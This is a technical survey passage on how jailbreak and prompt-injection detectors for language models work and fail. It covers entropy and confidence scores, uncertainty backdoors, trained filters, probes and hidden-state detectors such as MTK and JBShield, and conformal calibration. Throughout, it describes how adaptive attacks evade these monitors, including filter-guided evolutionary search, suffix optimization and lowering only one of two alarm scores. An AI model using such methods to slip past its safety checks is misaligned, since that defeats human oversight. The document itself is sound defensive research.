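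They found that average entropy was an unreliable signal and that the direction in which entropy moved was more informative. Their simplest measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If the entropies are 3.0, 2.6, 2.7, 2.1 and 1.8 and the harmful direction is down, three of the four steps count, so the score is 0.75. The harmful direction was down for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but up for Gemma 7B. The measure doesn't require training a classifier, but it does require examples of harmful prompts to determine which direction to use.

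About two thirds of the way through the network, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen3 and 0.759 on Gemma across six pairings of harmful and benign prompt collections. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the benign prompts with those from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in style, the averages fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen3 and 0.436 on Gemma.

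All three AUROCs are below 0.5, so the score ranked prompts in the wrong order more often than not. The lowest was 0.09, for Llama on harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT collection, which means a random harmless prompt scored as more suspicious than a random harmful one 91 percent of the time. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. They describe the result as a diagnostic, since ordinary users mostly don't write prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

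That is a fair defense of the score's behavior on everyday traffic, but it doesn't help against an attacker, who decides how a prompt is built. If a suspicious style makes harmless requests look harmful, an attacker may well be able to disguise a harmful request by writing it in an ordinary style. The experiment can't rule this out, because its harmful prompts came from standard collections and the researchers did not check whether any of them got a harmful answer. They leave attacks on the entropy trend to future work.

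### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Even without an attacker, wrong answers are not always uncertain, and semantic entropy misses any error that the model makes every time. Suppose a system samples ten answers to each question and abstains when the semantic entropy is above 0.5. The table shows three invented results.

| Question | Meanings of the ten answers | Semantic entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
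| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 10 | 0 | Answers, wrongly |
| What is the capital of Turkey? | Ankara 7, Istanbul 2, Izmir 1 | 0.80 | Abstains, though its usual answer is right |
| When did an obscure poet die? | four different years: 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.37 | Abstains, as it should |

In the first row, all ten answers fall into one group, however the model words them. This gives a score of 0, which always passes, so no threshold can fix the problem. In the second row, the system has the opposite problem and declines even though seven of ten answers are right.

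How often a model repeats the same error across samples depends greatly on the task. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested semantic entropy on seven question sets, using ten samples for most of them. On deliberately ambiguous trivia questions, all samples had the same meaning in 39 percent of the cases where the model was wrong. On summaries of synthetic financial texts containing easily confused names, the figure was 99 percent. On GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62. These results are much weaker than the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues measured in 2024, although the question sets were small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

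Pawar and colleagues suggest also using the probabilities of individual tokens, which can reveal doubt even when all the samples agree. This helped in many cases. But depending on the dataset, 21 to 56 percent of the wrong answers on which the samples agreed had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer. Neither kind of score detects these errors, because the model makes them consistently and with high confidence.

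An attacker who wants a system to give a wrong answer would look for errors of this kind. If the attacker plants a false claim in a document, the model could produce ten matching summaries that all repeat it. Jailbreaks may also get past an entropy threshold, because ten answers that give the same forbidden information have a semantic entropy of zero.

### Changing the confidence without changing the answer

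Attackers can also target the confidence estimate itself. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) demonstrates an attack on image classifiers that lowers the network's confidence in pictures it classifies correctly and raises its confidence in pictures it gets wrong. If a change to a picture would alter the predicted class, the program halves the change and tries again. Every prediction stays the same, so someone monitoring only accuracy would not notice the attack.

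Suppose a classifier labels three pictures correctly, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and a fourth incorrectly, with a confidence of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.80, it answers on the first three and abstains on the fourth. After the attack, its confidences on the first three might be 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, and its confidence on the fourth 0.85. It still labels three of the four pictures correctly, but it now abstains on those three and answers only on the fourth, which it gets wrong.

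The measure of damage was the error rate among accepted pictures, averaged over all possible thresholds. The attack changed each pixel value in pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by at most about 1.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could see only the predicted class and used ten other networks as stand-ins to choose the changes. Both networks' accuracy stayed the same, but the average error rate rose from 7.0 to 43.7 percent for ResNet50, which had the same design as the stand-ins, and from 6.9 to 18.5 percent for EfficientNetB0, which did not.

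An attack of the same size with full access to EfficientNetB0 made almost all of the model's 20 percent most confident predictions wrong. It also worked on SelectiveNet, a model trained specifically to reject pictures it would get wrong. The attack raised one version's error rate on accepted pictures from 0.67 percent to 8.29 percent.

Such changes can be smaller than those of ordinary adversarial examples because the attacker only has to reorder the confidences, without changing any picture's predicted class. The main practical obstacle is that the attacker must know which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model for this. They add that some attackers may not care which predictions are correct. Someone trying to bankrupt a lender, for example, could raise the confidence of every approval.

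*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of attack that don't require the attacker to know the right answers. An overconfidence attack damages the system's integrity by lowering the uncertainty of every input, so the system accepts predictions it should have rejected. An underconfidence attack damages the system's availability by raising the uncertainty, so the system or its users discard good predictions.

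The researchers tested only overconfidence attacks. Their most effective method on ordinary classification pushed the network further toward whichever class it already preferred, which lowers uncertainty whether or not the class is right. They also mixed 600 familiar pictures with 900 from classes the network had never seen. Without an attack, the uncertainty score was reasonably good at rejecting the unfamiliar pictures. When the researchers changed the pixel values of those pictures by up to 8 out of 255, the system could reject familiar pictures before unfamiliar ones.

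This attack is easier than the one Carlini and Wagner used on the dropout detector, since they also had to make the classifier wrong. It can be enough to get past an abstention threshold, because if the model's first choice is already wrong, the attacker only needs to make the model confident in that choice.

Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, were the easiest method to attack and dropout the hardest. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network. An ensemble may therefore improve on a single network but still be a poor choice against an attacker who knows about it.

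### Forcing needless abstention

An attacker may want a system to stop answering. For example, a rival could try to make a company's assistant useless, or someone could try to overload a hospital's staff with cases its software marks as uncertain. An abstention threshold lets the attacker do this without changing any of the system's answers.

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) manipulated models' uncertainty with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger in the prompt. They fine-tuned four open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They added the trigger to half of the training data and, on that half, trained each model to spread its probability almost evenly over the options while keeping its original first choice. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

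With six options, a model that gives its first choice a probability of 0.95 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.28. If the first choice drops to 0.18 and the others rise to 0.164, the entropy is 1.79, almost the maximum. The top choice has not changed, but any reasonable entropy threshold would now make the system abstain.

The attack succeeded on 97.2 percent of questions for one model and 100 percent for the other three when the trigger was a short piece of text. But Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, so these rates don't show how often uncertainty would have crossed a particular threshold. The backdoor also worked on medical questions, which the training data did not include, although the rate for Mistral 7B fell to 57.2 percent. The attacker needs to control the fine-tuning, which is realistic for a model downloaded from a stranger but not for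 one that a company trains and hosts itself.

Prompts alone can also lower confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) studies verbal confidence, where the model writes a number such as "80%" next to its answer. Companies can use this with any chatbot because it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but an attacker can use it just as easily, since every reply shows whether the last change raised or lowered the number.

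Their attacks changed the user's question, the operator's instructions or the worked example that shows the model how to report its confidence. Some replaced words with synonyms or introduced typing errors. Others searched for a string of words that lowers confidence on many questions when added to the operator's instructions. The researchers mainly tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models, using questions on medicine, law and general knowledge.

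The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30 percent. That would take a stated confidence of 90 down to 63, so a system that answers only above 70 would abstain. The answers often changed too, and in the worst case the model changed every answer it had originally got right. Obadinma and Zhu optimized only for lower confidence, so their results show that a prompt can force abstention, but not that it can make a model state high confidence in a wrong answer.

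A prompt's style may sometimes be enough to produce a misleading uncertainty score. The JailbreakBench prompts that produced misleading entropy-trend scores were harmless, and a filter using that score would tend to block them before it blocked real harmful requests. Getting a model to abstain more or less often by asking it to is harder, at least for some models. Zhang and colleagues cite 2026 work in which it was difficult to change how often an abstention-trained model answered through prompting. But an attacker doesn't need an instruction that works reliably, as an operator does, and can try many prompts and keep whichever works.

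It is difficult to protect against both kinds of attack with one threshold. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower stated confidence by 20 points. The threshold then has to be above 80 to reject a wrong answer that would normally get 60, but below 65 to keep a right answer that would normally get 85. One threshold can do both only if the normal gap between right and wrong answers is more than 40 points, twice the distance the attacker can move them.

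### Training against uncertainty attacks

A defender can try to reduce how far the attacker can move the score. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, call the range that an attacker can reach the uncertainty span. For an input *x* and changes δ within a budget ε, its width is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} H(x+\delta)\;-\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} H(x+\delta)$$

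where *H* is the entropy of the model's prediction. They argue that ordinary adversarial training also narrows this range.

Their argument uses a simplified case with two classes. If the true probability of a class is *z*, ordinary training should lead the model to predict *z*. Under adversarial training, with an attacker who can change the predicted probability by β, the best prediction becomes

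$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

When *z* is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the model predicts 0.82, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. Adversarial training therefore makes the model less confident overall. Entropy is highest on the border between the two classes, which is a good reason to expect that a network that keeps images away from the border also limits underconfidence attacks.

The argument about overconfidence attacks is weaker. Ledda and colleagues reason that an attacker who wants to bring entropy down to a given value must reduce it more if it starts higher. But an operator who sets the threshold using the new model's scores will also raise it, which cancels some or all of that advantage. A higher starting entropy doesn't determine whether the attacker can still give wrong answers lower entropy than right ones, which is what matters for the defense.

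They tested the idea on 23 publicly available, adversarially trained image classifiers, with 8,000 pictures from each of two datasets. They conclude that adversarial training makes uncertainty more trustworthy under attack, with no need for a special defense. By contrast, Galil and El-Yaniv had found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their own attack. The two findings may be compatible. A narrower range makes it harder to push any one score to an extreme, but if training also brings the scores of right and wrong answers closer together, a small push can still reverse their order.

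Defenses have worked less well in tests on language models. Zeng and colleagues tried three on the backdoored Mistral 7B, where the attack had succeeded every time. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the success rate at 100 percent. Removing words that raised a prompt's perplexity reduced it only to 98 percent. Zeroing the 20 percent of the model's parameters that were smallest in magnitude reduced it to 76.8 percent. Obadinma and Zhu also found that common defenses against their attacks on verbal confidence were mostly ineffective, and that some made matters worse.

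## Trained classifiers and detectors that read hidden states

Perplexity and entropy do not measure harm, and an attacker can often change either while still asking for the same thing. A score that depended on what a request means might be harder to change. Developers have tried to build such a score by training a classifier on examples of attacks and by reading the chatbot's internal state as it processes the prompt.

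### How the two kinds of detector produce a score

A trained prompt classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that outputs a number instead of text. Its developers label prompts as harmless or attacks, then adjust the model's parameters until the attacks score near 1 and the harmless prompts near 0. Such a classifier can flag a plainly worded harmful request that no perplexity threshold would catch, but it learns what attacks look like from the examples its developers had.

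The other kind of detector reads hidden states. Each layer of a language model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. The simplest detector, a linear probe, multiplies the numbers in a hidden state *h* by weights *w* that it learned from labeled prompts, adds a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

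$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2.0 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would block the prompt.

Probes need little extra compute because the chatbot computes its hidden states anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that they effectively complement text classifiers for detecting cyber misuse, though both performed worse when the kind of traffic changed. Hidden states still depend on wording. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), an ordinary typo causes a large shift in the hidden state at the altered token, but the shift fades quickly over the tokens that follow.

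Both kinds of detector still compare one score with a fixed threshold, so an attacker has the same task as before. The question is how much harder the better score makes that task.

### Four trained filters under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026) has the broadest test of trained filters. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses. Three added protective instructions to the prompt, three retrained the model on attacks, four were filters, and two relied on a secret meant to be hidden from the attacker. The researchers chose from four kinds of search: a gradient-based search, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search run by language models, and an online contest with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported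 success rates near zero.

The four filters were Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, while Model Armor is proprietary. The researchers tested them against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles tasks such as email and calendars. The attacker wants the agent to take an action the user did not request.

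The evolutionary search does not need gradients. A language model proposes text, the program runs the whole system on it, and a second model grades the result from 1 to 10. The program keeps the promising candidates and shows them to the first model, along with the filter's score, so it can write better ones. Each search could make up to 800 attempts. The table gives results in percent for two of the models Nasr and colleagues tested. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

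| Filter | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| PromptGuard | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Protect AI | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 49 | 39 |

(The Protect AI figures leave out some attacks that its filter made impossible, which may be why one is higher than the figure for no filter.)

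On Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the filters let through at least 90 percent of the attacks. The median successful search took 13 attempts without a filter and 21 to 46 with one, depending on the filter. PIGuard resisted attacks best on both models, but the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would remain resistant if tuned to a false-positive rate acceptable in practice.

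They explain the failures by examining the text that got through, much of which was not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user's instructions. A request to send a colleague a short message can be part of an honest email or an attack, depending on who wrote the email and what the user asked the agent to do. A filter that sees only the text can't distinguish the two, and better training on the same inputs would not supply the missing context. Blocking all such requests would also block a lot of ordinary office correspondence.

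The automated attacker saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a real attacker might not. The contest participants had less information. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organizers did not tell them that a defense might be in place. They still produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them. Some of these scenarios used other defenses.

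Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. This view is reasonable and fits the results for fixed attacks on some of the filters. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 30 percent of the time on unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26 percent of the time with PromptGuard, and never with PIGuard.

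*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a check that doesn't involve a learned score did better. It tested nine defense configurations against an AI system that tried to make a model reveal secrets and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Only one configuration held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. It used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it. Such code presumably works because the operator knows exactly what the secrets are, but nobody can write an equally exact check for "harmful advice".

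### Following a prompt through every layer

A detector inside the model can use more information than a text filter. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier detectors did not make full use of it because they read only one layer or a fixed group of layers, so an attacker could hide the attack in the others. Their detector, MTK, follows the prompt through the whole model.

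MTK starts with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. For example, using three instead of ten, if the nearest reference prompts are, in order, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmful and harmless, the harmless ones rank 1, 3 and 6, and their average is 3.3. If the three nearest prompts were all harmless, the average would be 2, the lowest possible value.

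Repeating this at every layer gives a list of averages. Zhang and colleagues expected the averages to stay low across layers for harmless prompts. They expected them to fluctuate for jailbreaks, because the model first represents a jailbreak much like the harmful request inside it and later like something it should answer. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, learns what the lists from harmless prompts look like and scores each new list by how unusual it is. The system blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

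To compare detectors under attack, they measured what can be called evasion success. It combines the attack success rate, measured as if there were no detector, with the share of attacks that the detector misses:

$$\text{evasion success} = \text{attack success rate} \times (1-\mathrm{TPR})$$

If 72 percent of attack prompts work on the model and the detector catches 76 percent, evasion success is 0.72 × 0.24, or 0.17.

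Each detector's threshold was set for a false-positive rate of 5 percent, using 200 ordinary prompts. GCG was adapted to each detector by adding the detector's score to the search objective. The table gives the evasion success on two models.

| Detector | What it measures | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | similarity of hidden states to a "refusal" direction | 0.78 | 0.90 |
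| SaP | whether the hidden state at one layer leaves a "safe" region | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| GradSafe | similarity of the prompt's gradients to those of unsafe prompts | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| HSF | output of a small classifier on the last layer | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Average of the four | | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| MTK | how unusual the list of averages is | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On Vicuna, the adapted attacks reduced the true-positive rate of all four earlier detectors to zero. MTK still caught 85 percent.

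The formula treats success and detection as independent, but the prompts that work may be easier or harder to detect than the rest. With a success rate of 72 percent and 24 percent undetected, the share of attacks that both work and go undetected could be anywhere from 0 to 24 percent. Even 24 percent is far below the results for the other detectors, so the comparison holds if the attacks on MTK were as good as those on the others.

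### How good was the attack on MTK?

The attacks on MTK may have been weaker than those on the other four detectors, whose scores have gradients an attacker can use. MTK's score depends on the order of the reference prompts, and a small change in a hidden state usually leaves that order the same, so there is no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GCG minimize substitutes for the score. One substitute pulled the hidden states toward all the harmless reference prompts, another pulled them toward the nearest one, and the third also pushed them away from the harmful ones. They tried each substitute on Llama 2 with nine weights, and the highest evasion success in the 27 settings was 0.19.

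For the second substitute, when the weight on resembling harmless prompts was 0.1, 75 percent of the attacks worked and MTK caught 75 percent. At weights of 0.3 and above, at most 5 percent worked and MTK caught all of them. Raising this weight should make attacks harder to detect, so these results suggest that the search was not working properly. Athalye and colleagues had listed similar warning signs for attacks on image classifiers.

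Other settings do support MTK. With the first substitute at a weight of 0.9, the detector caught only 29 percent of the attack prompts, but only 21 percent of them still worked on the model. The attacker could lower the score far but lost most of the attack's effect, as the binding assumption requires.

An attacker with full access could skip the substitutes and compute the real MTK score for each candidate prompt. The attacker could then keep only the prompts that score below the threshold, as Boreiko and colleagues did with perplexity, or give the scores to a language model that proposes new wordings, as Nasr and colleagues did with the trained filters. Neither approach needs a gradient. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts at every layer and still get a harmful answer. They tested the adaptive attacks only on Llama 2 and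 Vicuna, 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

JBShield, another detector that reads hidden states, gives reason for caution. Its designers reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded, including a version of GCG modified to target it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes a better attack that succeeded 46 percent of the time on average on Llama 3 8B. JBShield raises an alarm only if a "toxic" score and a "jailbreak" score both cross their thresholds, so an attacker needs to lower only one of them. The new attack lowered the toxic score, and recalibrating the detector with more examples did not stop it.

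Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that checks several layers and token positions for consistency. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7 percent of the time and needed 13 times the computation. As with MTK, this good result is against an attack that the detector's own designers wrote.

Attacks on simple probes have also worked, at least partly. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on one layer of Qwen3-4B caught every plain prompt injection at a 5 percent false-positive rate. After the researchers optimized a suffix against its score, the probe caught 48 percent, and the model still followed the injected instructions. The same suffix barely affected a separate text classifier, whose true-positive rate fell from 63 to 60 percent. An attacker facing both would need text that lowers both scores, which may well be harder to find, although Nasr and colleagues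 got past combinations of filters.

The search can be much simpler than GCG. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes an attack that takes 21 variants of a prompt and uses the one with the lowest probe score. On a Llama model, the probe caught 65 percent of the selected prompts, and the attack succeeded 30 percent of the time.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A detector can also fail by blocking harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this with harmless prompts they call pseudo-malicious, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. They kept the threshold that gave about 5 percent false positives on ordinary prompts and measured how many of the pseudo-malicious prompts each detector blocked.

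SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge each prompt, had the largest increase in false-positive rate, from 4 to 55 percent. The rate rose from 5 to 32 percent for HSF, from 5 to 12 percent for GradCuff and from 4 to 9 percent for GradSafe. Zhang and colleagues write that most detectors had a sharp increase, but HiddenDetect's rate rose only from 5 to 6 percent, and the rates for SaP and SmoothLLM fell slightly. SelfDefend was not one of the four detectors in the adaptive test, so its 55 percent rate cannot be paired with an evasion result from that test.

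MTK blocked only 2 percent of the pseudo-malicious prompts, but the test setup favored it. A quarter of its harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, the same collection as the test prompts. The researchers also chose only OR-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse, which probably removed the hardest cases for a detector that reads the model's internal state.

To make the comparison fairer, they added such prompts to the other detectors' training data. SelfDefend's false-positive rate on them fell from 55 to 26 percent, and it still caught 99 percent of ordinary GCG attacks. SaP's false-positive rate fell from 3 to 1 percent, but its true-positive rate on those attacks fell from 73 to 41 percent. New training data can therefore reduce false positives, but the accompanying loss in detection varies a lot between detectors.

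Moving the threshold can't do the same. For example, a question about a bomb-shaped cake might score 0.7 and a disguised attack 0.2 (these scores are also invented).

| Threshold | Harmless question (0.7) | Attack (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Blocked, wrongly | Blocked |
| 0.5 | Blocked, wrongly | Answered, wrongly |
| 0.8 | Answered | Answered, wrongly |

The harmless question scores higher than the attack, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the question. Classifying both prompts correctly requires changing the score so that the attack ranks higher.

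HSF had this problem on Llama 2, where it blocked 28 percent of the adapted attacks and 32 percent of the harmless prompts with alarming words. PIGuard had a milder form of the problem. It missed most of the adapted attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the agent it protected lost almost half of its ability to do ordinary work.

### An independent test of MTK

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, November 2026) ran MTK's published code on four open models and twelve jailbreak families. They used existing attack prompts without adapting them to any detector, so this was an easier test than the one MTK's designers had set.

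MTK blocked between 12 and 27 percent of harmless prompts from real users when its threshold was set to give 5 percent false positives on curated instructions. Recalibrating the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to between 3 and 5 percent but also lowered detection. The table gives the percentage of attacks that MTK caught. SAA, one of the twelve families, combines a template with a suffix found by random search, as PRS does.

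| Model | All families, 5% threshold | SAA, 5% threshold | All families, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57 | 11 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74 | 0.2 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 61 | 100 | 16 |
| Vicuna 7B | 55 | 3 | 37 |

In this test, MTK ranked prompts about as well overall as Zhang and colleagues had reported, with an average AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96. Its weakness appears only at a strict threshold. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against SAA but caught almost none of it at such a threshold. Other detectors also missed many attacks. At the 1 percent threshold, the best average detection rate among the four detectors that read the model's internals was 42 percent, for a linear probe on Llama 3.

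The SAA results also count against the idea behind MTK, whose designers expected jailbreaks to stand out by being less close to harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues combined the SAA template with 850 harmful requests, with and without the suffix. On Llama 3, MTK caught 97 percent of the prompts without the suffix but less than 1 percent of those with it. On every model except Mistral, SAA prompts had fewer harmful reference prompts among their close neighbors than ordinary harmless prompts did. MTK's designers had tried to produce a similar effect in their own adaptive attacks, but SAA, a public attack that wasn't aimed at MTK, came closer to achieving it.

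The low detection rates for SAA are not rates of successful evasion, because the test does not show how many of these prompts would have obtained harmful answers. Tehabsim and colleagues reused the suffixes without re-optimizing them for each request, and they counted every attack prompt whether or not it worked. When they checked 40 responses that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

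Detection also depended heavily on the choice of reference prompts. On Mistral, MTK caught between 0 and 100 percent of SAA prompts when the researchers redrew only the reference prompts. They then tried to fix this by replacing 200 of the harmful reference prompts with ones that resembled SAA. On Llama 3, this raised detection of SAA from 0.2 to 100 percent but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 79 to 73 percent. On Mistral, it lowered detection of SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47 to 10 percent.

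A windowed perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1 percent threshold, because the suffixes are unusual text. It caught a quarter of them on Vicuna. Running the filter alongside MTK would block the existing SAA prompts on those three models, but Boreiko and colleagues had already adapted PRS to get past a perplexity filter. It is still unknown whether strings adapted this way would also keep MTK's score low.

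## When the traffic differs from the calibration data

MTK blocked a much larger share of harmless prompts from real users than of the curated instructions used to set its threshold. Every fixed threshold depends on its calibration set in this way. Conformal calibration, a statistical method for choosing thresholds, provides a guarantee about the false-positive rate if the new traffic meets an exact condition.

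### A guarantee from counting ranks

Suppose an engineer has the scores of 999 benign prompts and wants a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent. With *n* scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. The filter blocks any prompt that scores higher than the 950th smallest score.

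This works because, if a new benign prompt is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are sorted. The filter blocks the prompt only if at least 950 old scores are lower, which puts its score in the top 50 positions. The chance of that is 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent, and ties between scores can only lower it.

The proof works for any score, however crude. It requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 prompts was equally likely. Prompts are exchangeable if they are drawn independently from one unchanging source, or if the engineer shuffles a set of prompts and sets one aside as the "new" one. A prompt written a year later, or by someone who had studied the filter, is not exchangeable with the sample.

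The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. A particular set of 999 independent prompts usually gives a true rate between about 3.7 and 6.4 percent.

The proof doesn't involve attacks, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many the filter misses. A filter that scored every prompt at random would satisfy the guarantee and catch only 5 percent of attacks. An engineer could calibrate on attacks instead, using the same rank argument behind the 2-in-51 chance of a miss calculated earlier for NVIDIA's filter. But that guarantee would require the next attack to be exchangeable with the calibration attacks, and an adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to write one that isn't.

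### Conformal abstention for language models

Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used conformal methods to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". Their method limits the expected share of questions that the model both answers and gets wrong, provided that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. On a dataset with long responses, the system abstained less often under the same guarantee when its score measured agreement among several sampled answers than when the score was the answer's log-probability.

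The method can't detect errors the model makes confidently, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration set contains them too. If the limit is 10 percent and the model is confidently wrong on 6 percent of calibration questions, the threshold has to keep other wrong answers to about 4 percent. An attacker can break the guarantee by sending only questions on which the model is confidently wrong. The system would then answer all of them incorrectly.

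The limit also allows a high error rate among the answers a user actually sees. If a system abstains on 900 of 1,000 questions and gets half of the other 100 wrong, only 5 percent of all questions end in a wrong answer, but a user who does get an answer might as well toss a coin. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore aim at the share of given answers that are correct. They score each answer by its perplexity and use the rank argument to control how often the model answers. Bayes' theorem then gives

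$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

where 1 − α is the share of questions the model should answer, *c* of the *n* calibration answers were correct, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the threshold keeps.

Suppose 600 of 999 calibration answers are correct and the engineer wants the model to answer half of all questions. The threshold is the 500th smallest score, and 450 of the correct answers fall at or below it. Then 1 − β is 450/601, or 0.749, and the bound is 0.749 / 0.501 × 0.601, or about 90 percent. The last factor estimates the model's true accuracy from the sample. With 999 questions, that estimate could easily be off by two or three percentage points, so the second guarantee is less exact than the first. Across six datasets, an improved confidence score that uses the model's hidden states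 brought the share of correct answers to 75.0 percent on average.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow explicitly for an unlucky calibration set. For each candidate threshold, they take the error rate $\hat R$ among the *m* calibration answers it accepts and add a margin for chance:

$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{2m}}$$

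Here γ is the probability that the true error rate is higher than this sum. They use the most permissive threshold for which the sum stays within the target. If a threshold accepts 500 answers and 20 are wrong, the observed error rate is 4 percent. With γ at 0.05, the margin is 5.5 points, and the sum of 9.5 percent meets a target of 10 percent. But an engineer who tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances to get a sum that is below the true error rate. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent, γ must fall to 0.0025, which raises the sum to 11.7 percent, and the threshold no longer qualifies. Dong and Shinnou's main theorem includes this correction. They leave it out of their experiments, arguing that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover their results.

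When no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. On a multiple-choice test with a 5 percent error target and a tighter version of the margin, Qwen2.5 14B answered 66 percent of the questions with an error rate of 4.4 percent. Vicuna 7B, which got 41 percent of all the questions wrong, had no qualifying threshold in any of 100 random splits of the data, so choosing a different threshold could not have fixed the problem. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, similarly explains why calibration alone cannot fix a score that ranks cases in the wrong order.

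### Innocent drift and chosen shift

Traffic can stop resembling the calibration set unintentionally, for example, when a company launches its chatbot in Finland, programmers start using it for code, or a news event brings in a new topic. An attacker can also change the traffic deliberately by choosing the kind of prompt the filter handles worst. Unintentional and deliberate changes affect different error rates.

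Suppose a service gets 10,000 benign prompts and 20 attacks a day, and its filter has a false-positive rate of 5 percent and a true-positive rate of 90 percent. In the second row of the table, a fifth of the benign prompts have changed from prose to code, and the filter blocks 30 percent of the code prompts. In the third row, the benign prompts stay the same, but the attackers have reworded theirs.

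| Traffic | False alarms | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | True-positive rate | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 500 | 5% | 18 | 90% | 518 |
| More code | 1,000 | 10% | 18 | 90% | 1,018 |
| Reworded attacks | 500 | 5% | 2 | 10% | 502 |

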